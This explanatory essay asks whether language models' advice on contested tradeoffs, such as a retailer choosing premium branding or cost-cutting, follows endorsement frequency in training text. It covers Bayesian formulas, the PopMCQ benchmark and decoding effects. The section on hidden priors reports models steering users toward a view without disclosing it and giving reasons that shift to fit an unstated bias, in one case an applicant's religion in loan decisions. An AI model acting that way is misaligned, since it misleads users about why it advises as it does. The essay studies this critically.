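# Do AI Recommendations Follow Popular Opinion? Web Discourse, Training and Advice on Contested Tradeoffs

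## What it means for a recommendation to follow popular opinion

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous quantities of text. People now ask them for advice on questions that have no single correct answer, such as how a firm should compete, whether a government should keep a policy, or whether to change careers. A model could answer by weighing the facts the user supplied, or by favoring whichever position writers have endorsed most often. Levina, in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, suspects that models favor the popular position, at least in business strategy, and likens them to junior consultants "parroting what’s popular rather than what’s right for a particular situation."

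The charge that AI recommendations follow popular opinion includes three claims: that models have stable leanings, that these leanings match the popularity of positions in text, and that this popularity caused them. Some of these can be true without the others. A model could strongly favor an unpopular option, or favor a popular one only because its developers trained it to be cautious.

### A retailer's question

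Suppose the owner of a chain of discount stores asks a model whether to cut costs and compete on price or to build a premium brand. Strategy courses teach this choice through the work of Michael Porter, who called the two options cost leadership and differentiation. Both have drawbacks, according to a textbook chapter on CUNY Pressbooks. A cost leader spends less on research and marketing, so it may miss changes in what customers want, and a price war with rivals can wipe out everyone's profit. A differentiator can charge more but has to keep spending to stay different, while competitors copy its features and some shoppers decide that the store brand is good enough. Experts disagree even about whether a firm must choose. Porter warned that companies trying both end up "stuck in the middle", yet Southwest Airlines and Nike both combined cost-cutting with a distinctive product.

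A question like this is a *contested tradeoff*, a choice between options that each give up something of value, where informed people disagree and no answer is correct for every case. Companies answer it in opposite ways. In August 2026, the chief executive of the sportswear maker Under Armour bet that shoppers would pay a premium, despite signs of soft demand (Howland, 2026, *Will people pay more for Under Armour?*). The following month, Target cut prices on nearly 2,000 home and apparel products (James, 2026, *Target cuts prices as consumer sentiment sours*).

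*Fit* is how strongly the facts and goals stated in a case favor one option over another. A low-cost strategy fits best where buyers are very sensitive to price and the product is hard to differentiate. If the owner tells the model that customers compare every price tag and that rivals stock the same goods, the facts favor cutting costs.

The department store chain J.C. Penney lost sales after adopting a strategy that fit its customers poorly. Its chief executive, Ron Johnson, had earlier pioneered a successful "cheap chic" strategy at Target, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *JCPenney ousts CEO*. At Penney, he sold boutique brands at fixed prices to "customers raised on clearance sales," as Fortune's *Former Apple retail chief Ron Johnson fired from J.C. Penney* (2013) describes them. Revenue fell 25 percent in a year, from $17.26 billion to $12.98 billion, according to MPR News'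 *JC Penney ousts CEO Ron Johnson* (2013). This one case cannot prove that a different plan would have worked, and Johnson changed the brands and the pricing together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Still, a similar idea of his had done well with Target's shoppers.

*Discourse popularity* is how often writers in a body of text endorse a position rather than just mention it. For example, the CUNY chapter cites several studies in which differentiation was more likely than cost leadership to bring higher profits, though cost leadership was more likely to bring market share. A model trained on thousands of passages praising distinctive brands might lean toward the premium option before the owner has described any stores.

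### How a model acquires a leaning

Developers build a model in stages. Most publish only an outline of this process, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models, so *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is a useful guide to how it works.

The first stage, *pretraining*, adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, much of it from crawled web pages and academic PDFs. The result is a *base model*, which tends to continue text rather than answer questions. Given the opening of an article on retail strategy, it will write a plausible next paragraph, based on what such articles usually recommend. But even a base model's training data is not a plain sample of public writing. The Olmo team selected and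 filtered its sources, then finished the base model by training it on a further 100 billion tokens rich in code, mathematics and question answering, including some instructions and worked reasoning.

Next, in *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to respond to requests by training on examples paired with good answers. Then, in *preference tuning*, people, or models standing in for them, judge which of two answers is better, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Developers often train a separate *reward model* on human comparisons so that it can score answers in bulk. Olmo 3's training finished with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. For much of the mathematics and code in these tasks, a computer can check the result.

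Commercial models are trained in a broadly similar way. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 was trained on public internet text, other datasets and text generated by models, and then trained toward values set out in a document the company calls a constitution. Anthropic also has crowd workers choose the answers they prefer. A model's tendency to recommend premium brands could therefore come from web text, the crowd workers' tastes or a deliberate choice by the developer.

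In probability theory, a *prior* is what someone believes before seeing the evidence. For a model giving advice, it is the model's leaning when the question includes no details of the specific case, such as stores, customers or accounts. The *popularity prior* is the part of that leaning that comes from discourse popularity.

Some leaning may be unavoidable if the model is to give a definite answer. Venugopal (2026), in *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models*, gives the example of two students competing for a scholarship. One has a grade average of 9.5 and moderate financial need, and the other has 8.7 and severe need. The first student wins if the criterion is merit, and the second if it is need. The question doesn't specify a criterion, so a model that simply names a winner has supplied its own. Venugopal calls any such criterion a bias, which is a broad use of the word. The argument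 is conceptual. It shows that the model must get a criterion from somewhere, and popular opinion is only one possible source. The retailer's question also lacks a criterion wherever the owner leaves a goal unstated. An owner who would rather run a small, admired chain than a large one could read the same facts about price-conscious shoppers and reasonably choose the premium brand.

### The claim as a formula

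Call the premium brand A and cost-cutting B. The claim that advice follows popularity then becomes:

log-odds of recommending A over B = *w* × log(endorsements of A ÷ endorsements of B) + evidence from the case + other influences

Odds of 4 to 1 mean four recommendations of A for every one of B, so A gets 80 percent. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so separate influences add up. The weight *w* sets how much the balance of endorsements counts.

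As an invented example, suppose that endorsements in the training text favor the premium brand by 4 to 1, the owner's facts favor cost-cutting by 3 to 1, and nothing else matters. With *w* = 1, the natural logarithms are 1.39 for the premium brand and 1.10 against it. The difference of 0.29 in its favor converts to odds of 4 to 3, so the model recommends the premium brand 57 percent of the time, even though everything the owner said about the stores favored cost-cutting.

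| Weight *w* | Chance of recommending A on the bare question | Chance once the owner's facts are in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 40% |
| 1 | 80% | 57% |
| 2 | 94% | 84% |

At *w* = 0, popularity has no effect and the recommendation depends only on the facts. At *w* = 2, the 4-to-1 majority counts as 16 to 1 and outweighs the facts. The tipping point is near *w* = 0.79, where the two cancel. The facts cut the odds of A to a third in every row, so a model can respond to details exactly as much as it should and still recommend the popular option because its starting odds favored that option too heavily. An owner who asks once sees only a single answer, which may sound confident, and none of these percentages.

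The additive shape comes from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, under which the log-odds after seeing evidence equal the log-odds before it (the prior) plus the strength of the evidence. Some evidence supports applying this rule to language models. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave an open model up to 128 sample answers from a made-up persona and measured how readily it adopted the persona. An equation of this form predicted the model's answer probabilities on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98. But the model saw sample answers, not facts about a business, and the researchers inferred the prior from its behavior without counting anything in the training text. Their result supports adding the terms together but doesn't establish whether endorsements belong in the prior.

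The weight has a precedent in economics. In 1980 David Grether generalized Bayes' rule by giving the prior and the evidence separate weights. As *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) explains, a weight below 1 on the prior means neglecting what one already knew, and a weight above 1 means relying on it too heavily. *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) estimates the weights at 0.68 for the prior and 2.20 for the evidence among people in an experiment, which means they gave their starting beliefs too little weight and overreacted to what they saw.

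The *w* in the retailer's formula also converts a count of endorsements into a degree of belief. So *w* = 1 is not automatically the right value, because ten thousand posts repeating one bestseller hardly amount to ten thousand independent judgments.

A weak response to evidence can also look like a strong prior. All the models tested in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) shifted less on new evidence than Bayes' rule implies, though larger models came closer to it. The reason for the shortfall was unclear. If a model counted the retailer's facts at half strength and kept *w* at 1, it would recommend the premium brand 70 percent of the time, and someone who saw only that figure could wrongly conclude that the model gave popular opinion extra weight.

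### Four things called popularity

"Popular" can refer to how often text mentions a position, how often text endorses it, what share of people hold it, or what share act on it. Penney's policy of fixed prices without sales shows how these can differ. Fortune's report of Johnson's dismissal counts as a mention of the policy but not an endorsement, because it describes the strategy as a spectacular failure. If most shoppers in a survey agreed that one honest price is better than a coupon, the policy would be popular as an opinion. But Penney's actual customers, according to an account quoted in The Christian Science Monitor, wanted to see a price comparison on the tag and went elsewhere when they did not get one.

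Linguists and computer scientists have long known that how often text mentions something is a poor guide to how often it happens. They call this problem *reporting bias*, and it arises because people write about what is striking and leave out what everyone knows. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives an example from earlier work, in which news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may be more common. Language models can partly correct for this bias, according to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), but they still tend to reflect the biases of their training text. Published opinion is probably skewed in a similar way, because consultants and journalists publish their views on strategy far more often than managers of discount chains do.

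Much of the existing research on "popularity bias" concerns familiarity rather than endorsement, which limits what it can show about recommendations. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) measures the popularity of a multiple-choice answer by views of its Wikipedia page. Across 22 models, those views tracked the probability each model assigned to the name itself, with an average rank correlation of 0.70. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) measures exposure directly in the open Olmo training corpus. Models' judgments of which things were popular matched this exposure better than they matched Wikipedia's figures, most clearly in larger models and in side-by-side comparisons. This is good evidence that how often something appears in training text affects models, but it covers only named things, and the researchers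 left claims to future work. A model may know a name well without recommending what it refers to, so these studies don't provide the measure of endorsement that the formula requires.

### Why the prior is hidden

A reply to the retailer would typically discuss its customers, its margins and the competitor across the road. It would be unlikely to mention that the model leaned toward premium brands before reading any of these details. *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes the strategy researchers' warning that a model can "sound highly tailored to your situation" while steering many users toward the same few trends.

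*Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) found an example of this in advice on whether a small team should build on REST or GraphQL, two ways for programs to exchange data. When forced to choose, the model Qwen3.8-27B picked REST. It argued well for GraphQL when a user asked it to, but when a user leaning toward GraphQL asked for help deciding, it made a case for REST. Across the six models studied, 85 percent of the replies that argued against a user's stated position never mentioned that the model had a view. The researchers did not trace where the views came from, so the study shows a hidden leaning but not whether it reflects popular opinion.

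The reasons a model gives can even change to fit its leaning. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) defines an *unverbalized bias* as a factor that systematically shifts a model's decisions without appearing among its stated reasons. In the paper's example, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. It rejected one, citing the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, and approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. The overall effect was small, 3.7 percentage points in favor of minority religions across 2,500 applications, but the model cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the replies where its decision flipped. "Hidden" here means that a reader can't see the factor in the reply, and doesn't imply intent to deceive.

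Their method compares two versions of a prompt, with and without the suspected factor. This is hard to do for popularity, because a researcher can't remove a million approving web pages from a trained model between prompts the way they can delete a sentence from a loan file.

### Other sources of one-sided advice

Several other tendencies can affect a recommendation, and they fall under "other influences" in the formula. One is *sycophancy*, which means moving toward the view the user has expressed. If a model recommends the premium idea out of sycophancy because the owner says they like it, a second owner with the same stores and the opposite taste should get the opposite advice. A popularity prior would pull both recommendations toward the same option.

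*Status quo bias* is favoring an option because the question presents it as already in place. A model with this bias would recommend that a discount chain stay cheap and that an otherwise identical premium chain stay premium.

A model is sensitive to option order if it favors whichever choice comes first, or last, in the question. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) separates this effect from that of frequency by presenting every pair in both orders. A regression, a statistical formula like the one above, then predicts the model's choice from how often each item occurred in training, its position in the question and its true value. Unlike those comparisons, the retailer's question has no right answer, so a researcher using the same method needs to replace the true value with a measure of fit.

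## How to separate popularity from fit

Suppose a model reads ten retailers' cases and recommends building a premium brand in eight of them. It may be following popular opinion, or a premium brand may be the better choice for those eight retailers. The wording may also have influenced the model, since "premium" sounds better than "cheap", or the question may always have listed that option first. Separating these explanations requires a measure of endorsement, cases in which the better option changes, controls for wording and order, and human judgments for comparison.

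### What a decisive test needs

Researchers have to measure endorsement in the training text. If they infer from models' recommendations that premium brands are popular, they have assumed that recommendations follow popularity, which is what they are trying to test.

The cases should come in pairs, with facts that favor the premium brand in one version and favor cost-cutting about as strongly in the other. Suppose a model recommends the premium brand 90 percent of the time when the facts favor it and 60 percent of the time when they favor cost-cutting. In log-odds, these rates are 2.20 and 0.41. Because facts of equal strength on opposite sides cancel out, the average, 1.30, is the model's leaning, equivalent to odds of about 3.7 to 1 for the premium brand. Half the difference, 0.90, is the effect of the facts, equivalent to odds of about 2.5 to 1 for the option they favor.

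A single pair of options can't show where the leaning comes from. The researcher needs many tradeoffs, including some where writers overwhelmingly endorse one option and some where they split evenly, to see whether the leaning grows with the majority. The rate at which it grows is the weight *w* in the retailer's formula. But a match between text and advice wouldn't prove that popularity caused the advice, since writers may endorse an option often because it often works. The most direct proof would come from changing the training text and retraining the model.

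Small changes to a question can also change a model's answer. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, asked eight models about 32 US Supreme Court cases. They used three wordings of each question, with the two possible answers in both orders, and collected five replies to each of the six forms. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, tested 239 policy statements, each in its original wording, three paraphrases, a negation and a version with the opposite meaning. A model's answers on childcare aren't stable if it agrees both that childcare should be free and that it shouldn't. Ceron's team combined each version with 12 sets of instructions and collected 30 replies to every combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement.

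For the retailer, a researcher would also vary the labels, because "premium" and "budget" carry connotations. One version could describe the choice as charging more for distinctive goods or charging less for standard ones. Other versions would present each strategy in turn as the one the chain already follows, to cancel out status quo bias.

Someone also has to decide which option each set of facts favors, since a contested tradeoff has no agreed answer. Retail experts could judge the cases without seeing the model's advice. If nearly all of them would cut costs and the model still recommends the premium brand, its leaning is probably a mistake. If they favor premium brands as often as the model does, the leaning may be sound, or the experts may have learned from the same business books. Xu and colleagues compared models with at least 1,500 survey respondents per court case and with the justices'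 votes. A model that resembles web text may also resemble the public, so they tested whether models matched the text significantly more closely than they matched people.

### Measuring endorsement in text

The simplest approach is to count phrases. *Infini-gram* (2024) presents a search engine that uses a suffix array, an index of every position in the text, sorted by the words that follow it. All copies of "build a premium brand" are next to each other in the index, so the engine can count them by finding the first and last, without reading the whole corpus. It can count a phrase in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens in under 20 milliseconds on average. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) presents a toolkit that can also find duplicates, so a researcher can count a widely copied article only once.

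Counts of mentions are misleading, though. A count of the phrase "build a premium brand" would include "Never build a premium brand". "Differentiation" is also a term in calculus and cell biology. Writers can also argue for low prices without using the words "cost leadership". One document that Xu and colleagues retrieved for a case on handgun bans mentions that Barack Obama had once supported such a ban. A phrase count would include it, even though reporting a politician's support for a ban isn't endorsing one.

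Classifying documents by stance solves part of this problem. Xu and colleagues searched training corpora for keywords from each case, then had Llama 3 70B rate each document's support for the court's decision from 1 to 5 or mark it as unrelated. The model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with a human annotator's on 60 documents, compared with 0.76 between two human annotators on 20 documents. The model therefore came fairly close to human reliability, though the samples were small. Keyword search still misses documents that argue the point without using those keywords.

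Ceron and colleagues drew random samples instead, including about 474,000 documents from Olmo 3's pretraining text. Two models picked out the documents with a left or right leaning, and a third labeled their stance on eight policy issues. The score for each issue is:

stance = (*S* − *O*) ÷ (*S* + *O*)

*S* is the number of documents supporting the policy and *O* is the number opposing it. If the same method found 400 documents endorsing premium brands and 100 endorsing cost-cutting, the same 4-to-1 majority as in the retailer's example, the score would be 0.6. Random sampling avoids the need to choose keywords, but most of the documents it draws are irrelevant. On average, only 5.4 percent of the pretraining documents had a political leaning, and the share that compares retail strategies is probably far smaller.

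The labels were also more reliable for some topics than others. On 200 documents, two annotators agreed closely about environmental protection, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For restrictive financial policy, kappa was only 0.48.

Labeling errors can make a model seem more biased toward popular opinion than it is. Suppose documents favor premium brands 4 to 1, and the classifier mislabels 20 percent of the documents on each side. The measured majority will be only about 2.1 to 1. A model that recommends the premium brand at odds of 4 to 1, exactly matching the text, will then appear to exaggerate popular opinion, with a *w* of about 1.8 instead of 1.

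Tradeoffs need different labels from policies, because a writer who praises premium brands hasn't necessarily rejected low prices. Much good advice is also conditional, such as advice to compete on price when customers can't tell products apart. A classifier should record conditional advice separately, because such advice can teach a model which facts favor which option. Both teams found that models' answers tended to match the stances in the text, but neither experimented with changing that text.

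### PopMCQ: varying fame when the right answer is known

The effect of popularity is easier to test on questions with a right answer, because nobody has to judge fit. The most carefully controlled such test is PopMCQ, a benchmark of 12,210 multiple-choice questions from *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, which measures popularity by Wikipedia page views. The researchers took factual questions from four existing datasets and had GPT-4o suggest 20 wrong answers to each. They then built six versions of every question, keeping the right answer the same in five of them and varying how famous the wrong options were. They also shuffled the options to control for order.

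They tested 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. All are much weaker than the best models available in late 2026. The table gives the tested models' average accuracy on each version, before and after PopDebias, a correction the researchers propose.

| Wrong options | Accuracy | With PopDebias |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.5% | 49.6% |
| The three most famous, all more famous than the right answer | 43.8% | 75.8% |
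| High, medium and low fame, all more famous than the right answer | 42.4% | 64.5% |
| One very famous, two of medium fame | 40.1% | 55.9% |
| All less famous than the right answer | 43.3% | 45.8% |
| One very famous, two obscure; "None of the above" is right | 14.5% | 25.9% |

The paper's account of how fame affects an answer is:

probability of an option ∝ popularity prior × popularity-free belief

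The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results must be rescaled to add up to 100 percent. The popularity-free belief is the probability the model would assign to the option if fame had no effect. After taking logarithms, the formula is a sum like the retailer's, with fame in place of endorsement.

### Testing the headline numbers

The paper's most striking results come from the version with the three most famous wrong options. Models reportedly chose "popular but wrong" answers 66 percent of the time on one dataset, MuSiQue. That figure can't be right as stated, because the paper's own tables put the models' total error rate on MuSiQue at 63.1 percent. Even if it were right, it wouldn't by itself show that models favor popular answers, because all the wrong options are famous and random guessing would pick one 75 percent of the time.

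The paper also reports a correlation of about −0.89 between being right and the fame of the chosen option. The design largely guarantees this. Every wrong option is more famous than the right one, so every error is a "popular" error, whatever the model's reason for making it. If all the right answers ranked below all the wrong ones in fame, with no ties, a model that answered a share *p* of the questions correctly would have a rank correlation of:

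−√(3*p*(1 − *p*))

For random guessing, *p* is 0.25 and the correlation is −0.75. At the models' average accuracy of 43.8 percent, the correlation would be −0.86 even with no preference for famous options, which is close to the reported figure. The claim that the bias persists in larger models relies on the same measure. Within the Qwen2.5 family, accuracy rose from 37.4 percent in the smallest model to 57.8 percent in the largest, while the correlation only moved from −0.895 to −0.845.

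Accuracy is better evidence, because it falls only if the famous options lead models away from the right answer. On average it didn't fall, with models scoring 42.5 percent with random wrong options and 43.8 percent with the most famous ones. On MuSiQue, accuracy barely changed for some small models, going from 26.0 to 26.1 percent for Gemma-3-1B and from 28.6 to 28.3 percent for Llama-3.2-1B. It dropped from 38.0 to 33.3 percent for Llama-3.2-3B but rose from 34.9 to 48.3 percent for Phi-2.

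The researchers suggest that accuracy can rise because the most famous options may have little to do with the question and so be easy to rule out. If so, a wrong option's fame could still draw models toward it while its irrelevance makes it easier to reject, and the two effects would partly cancel. A cleaner test would compare wrong options that are equally plausible but differ in fame. GPT-4o had already rated each candidate's plausibility, so the researchers could have matched options this way.

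To show that fame and not ignorance causes errors, the researchers also looked for questions that a model got wrong with famous wrong options but right with obscure ones. These made up 29.1 percent of the errors. But the averages imply that the reverse was more common on EntityQuestions, which supplies 9,584 of the 12,210 questions. Average accuracy there was 51.0 percent with the famous options and 44.6 percent with the obscure ones. Since models were right only with the obscure options on 14.2 percent of questions, they must have been right only with the famous options on 20.6 percent. The researchers also used random wrong options when they couldn't find enough obscure ones, which weakens the comparison.

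In another check, five models first answered MuSiQue questions without seeing any options. On the questions they got right, they scored only 52.0 percent when shown options that included famous wrong answers. This suggests that seeing a list of options can lead a model away from an answer it can give without one. Showing that fame caused the drop would require a higher score on the same questions with wrong options that are equally plausible but obscure.

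Average accuracy drops from 42.5 to 40.1 percent when one very famous option appears beside two of medium fame. This is the clearest sign of an effect on average accuracy, but it is far smaller than you would expect from the headline numbers. When "None of the above" is right, models score 14.5 percent, which is worse than guessing, but this may be only because they tend to avoid that answer.

### What PopDebias corrects

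PopDebias tries to divide the popularity prior out of a model's answer. It first uses a sample of questions with known answers, by default 10 percent of the data, to learn to predict how much more famous the model's choice is than the right answer. For each new question, this prediction sets the strength of the correction, *b*. PopDebias then multiplies each option's probability by:

1 − *b* × (fame of the option ÷ fame of the most famous option)

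In the paper's example, a model assigns 40 percent probability to a famous wrong answer and 20 percent to the right answer, which is less than half as famous. With *b* = 0.732, the wrong answer gets a weight of 0.268 and the right one gets 0.722. After rescaling, the wrong answer has 22 percent and the right one has 30 percent, the highest of the four. A last step moves all the probabilities closer together to reduce overconfidence, without changing their order.

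When every wrong option was more famous than the right answer, PopDebias raised average accuracy from 43.8 to 75.8 percent. But in that version of the test, a program that always picked the least famous option would score 100 percent without reading the question. Falcon-7B's accuracy on EntityQuestions rose from 27.4 percent, barely better than guessing, to 81.4 percent after the correction. Correcting a bias can uncover knowledge the bias was hiding, but Falcon-7B had shown little knowledge beforehand, so most of its gain probably came from using obscurity as a clue to the right answer.

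The 7.2-point gain with random wrong options is a fairer estimate of how much PopDebias helps. Even that may be too high, because the right answers in these datasets are often obscure, so favoring less famous options improves accuracy whether or not the model favors popular ones. Warning models not to rely on popularity had inconsistent effects. With the famous wrong options on MuSiQue, a warning raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 45.5 to 48.3 percent but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 42.0 to 37.8 percent.

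### From famous names to endorsed positions

Programming has a case closer to the retailer's, in which a popular option fits the job poorly. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) gave eight models five software projects for which Python, a very widely used language, was a poor choice. The models still used Python most often in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. For a library that runs many tasks in parallel, six of the eight models mostly wrote Python and the other two mostly wrote C++.

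This is better evidence than PopMCQ that models can favor a familiar option over one that fits, but it doesn't show that they were following endorsements. Models have seen a lot of Python code and may write it more reliably than other languages, which would be a reason to choose it even if no one had recommended it. A similar explanation is harder to apply to the retailer, because recommending a premium brand takes no more skill than recommending lower prices.

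PopMCQ's basic method carries over to contested tradeoffs. Researchers can hold the question fixed, vary popularity, include cases where the popular option is better, and compare the results with chance. The additive formula may also carry over if a count of endorsements replaces page views. PopDebias can't correct business advice as it stands, because it sets the strength of its correction using questions with known answers.

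Popularity is also harder to vary for strategies than for names. PopMCQ could replace a famous wrong answer with an obscure one and leave the rest of the question unchanged, but no other strategy differs from "build a premium brand" only in having fewer writers endorse it.

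## How pretraining turns frequent opinions into leanings

During pretraining, a model improves by assigning higher probability to the text that comes next. If most articles on how a retailer should compete recommend a premium brand, a model that gives this recommendation a high probability will predict them better than one that doesn't. A model can therefore acquire a leaning that nobody intended.

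### Why an 80/20 split produces 80/20 predictions

Pretraining minimizes a quantity called the *cross-entropy loss*. For each token in the training text, the loss is:

loss = −log *q*(next token | preceding text)

Here *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 when *q* is 1, 0.69 when *q* is 0.5 and 4.61 when *q* is 0.01. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss.

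Take 100 articles that open with the same question about a retailer. Eighty go on to recommend a premium brand and 20 recommend cutting costs. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each recommendation as a single token, and assume that the openings give no clue about which one is coming. If the model gives the premium brand a probability of *q*, then:

average loss = −0.8 log *q* − 0.2 log(1 − *q*)

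The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which means 0.8 ÷ *q* = 0.2 ÷ (1 − *q*), so *q* = 0.8.

| Probability given to the premium brand | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.54 |
| 99% | 0.93 |
| 100% | Infinite |

A model that is overconfident in the more popular option incurs a high loss on the other 20 articles. The best prediction copies the frequencies in the text, so endorsements of 4 to 1 produce odds of 4 to 1. In the retailer's formula, that is a weight *w* of 1. The loss doesn't depend on whether the advice is good, and ten copies of one article count ten times unless the developer removes duplicates.

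Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested how closely small models match frequencies by training them from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared with one correct and one incorrect solution. When the incorrect solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct answer gained no advantage from being true. A model with 86 million parameters gave it 48.8 percent of the probability divided between the two answers, and in a related experiment, models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters gave it between 49.3 and 50.7 percent.

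Random errors did worse than their frequency would predict. In the 86-million-parameter model, the correct answer got 59.0 percent against them. When each correct solution competed with four different random errors, it made up 20 percent of the solutions but got 36.1 percent of the probability. A model might similarly favor a strategy that writers all recommend in the same terms over a more popular one whose supporters disagree about the details. This is only an analogy, because a model can learn the rules of arithmetic, and retail strategy has no such rules.

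Models can also exaggerate a majority. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, fine-tuned three base models on survey answers from pairs of groups that disagreed, such as Democrats and Republicans, varying one group's share of the answers from 0 to 100 percent. When the fine-tuned models answered directly, they were more one-sided than the training mixture on questions the training had covered. This held when the researchers measured the models' full probabilities instead of only their top answers. The leaning carried over more weakly to other questions. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers came close to the mixture.

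This result shows that a real model's predictions can differ noticeably from the 80/20 split that minimizes the loss. It doesn't show that pretraining exaggerates majorities, because fine-tuning on a small set of reworded survey questions is very different from pretraining on trillions of tokens.

### How decoding turns a majority into near-certainty

*Decoding* is the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text. *Greedy decoding* always takes the likeliest token, so an 80/20 split becomes 100/0 and every owner who asks hears "premium". The alternative is to sample at random according to the probabilities, adjusted by a setting called the *temperature*, *T*:

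adjusted probability ∝ (original probability)^(1/*T*)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the formula squares the odds, so 4 to 1 becomes 16 to 1. The table shows the effect on the bare question and on the earlier example, where *w* is 1 and the owner's facts favor cost-cutting by 3 to 1.

| Temperature | Premium brand on the bare question | Premium brand once the owner's facts are in |
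|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 57% |
| 0.7 | 88% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 64% |
| 0.25 | 99.6% | 76% |
| Greedy | 100% | 100% |

Lowering the temperature never changes which option is ahead, because it scales up the effects of popularity and evidence equally. If the owner's facts favored cost-cutting by 5 to 1, the model would recommend cost-cutting every time under greedy decoding. But greedy decoding hides how close the decision was, because a 57 percent leaning and a 99 percent leaning produce the same advice.

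Sampling at a low temperature can also mislead researchers. At a temperature of 0.5, a model that matches the text exactly on the bare question will seem to have a *w* of 2. Ceron and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both sampled at a temperature of 1, which avoids this problem.

Greedy decoding picks the most common answer, which isn't always the majority view. If 40 percent of articles recommend a premium brand, 30 percent recommend matching rivals' prices and 30 percent recommend cutting costs, the model will recommend the premium brand even though 60 percent of them favor low prices. Krestnikov notes that correct answers can benefit in the same way when wrong answers are split. With greedy decoding, his largest main model solved 52.8 percent of test problems after training on random errors and 35.5 percent after training on a consistent false rule. Some of that gap may exist only because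 random errors divide their probability among many wrong answers.

### How context selects the relevant documents

In the 80/20 example, every article opened with the same question. Real articles describe different businesses, and a model lowers its loss by predicting what follows each description. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 articles on retail strategy recommend a premium brand, but only 300 of the 1,000 about discount chains do. After an opening about a discount chain, the best prediction gives a premium-brand recommendation a probability of 30 percent rather than 80.

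So pretraining can teach a model to recommend what fits the situation, as long as writers adapt their advice to the facts and mention those facts. If a model still favors the premium brand for a discount chain, it either failed to draw on the relevant articles or learned from one-sided ones.

The model can fail because few articles match the case. Perhaps no one has written about a discount chain with loyal customers, an expensive lease and a new rival across the road. The model then has to generalize from partly similar articles, most of which may recommend premium brands.

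Incidental wording can also affect the model's answer. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of earlier research, reports that models' factual predictions depended heavily on how researchers phrased the prompt. These predictions also correlated with how often the answer had appeared alongside the prompt's words in the training data. An owner who mentions the "brand" of soap on the shelves might therefore nudge the model toward articles about brand-building.

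Some documents also have more influence than others. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, found that when training texts conflicted, models favored information from formal texts and texts with fewer spelling errors. Larger models showed a stronger preference. Models tended to favor features that signaled agreement with most of the data, and the researchers could create new preferences by changing which features signaled it. A polished consulting report might therefore influence a model more than a store manager's forum post, so a raw count of endorsements is only a rough guide to what a model learns.

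Even the language of a question can lead a model to draw on different documents. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared the answers in a single language, without knowing which prompt language had produced each one. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favorable to the Chinese government 75.3 percent of the time for questions about China, and about 50 percent of the time for other questions, as expected by chance. The facts were the same in both languages, but Chinese and English writers describe the government differently.

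### Political text and political answers

Ceron and colleagues offer the broadest comparison between the opinions endorsed in training text and those in model outputs. They chose three families of open models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, because their pretraining data doesn't overlap. For Olmo 3 they also examined the data for supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning.

| Dataset | Use | Documents analyzed | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
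|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, late pretraining | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO mix | Olmo 3, preference tuning | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

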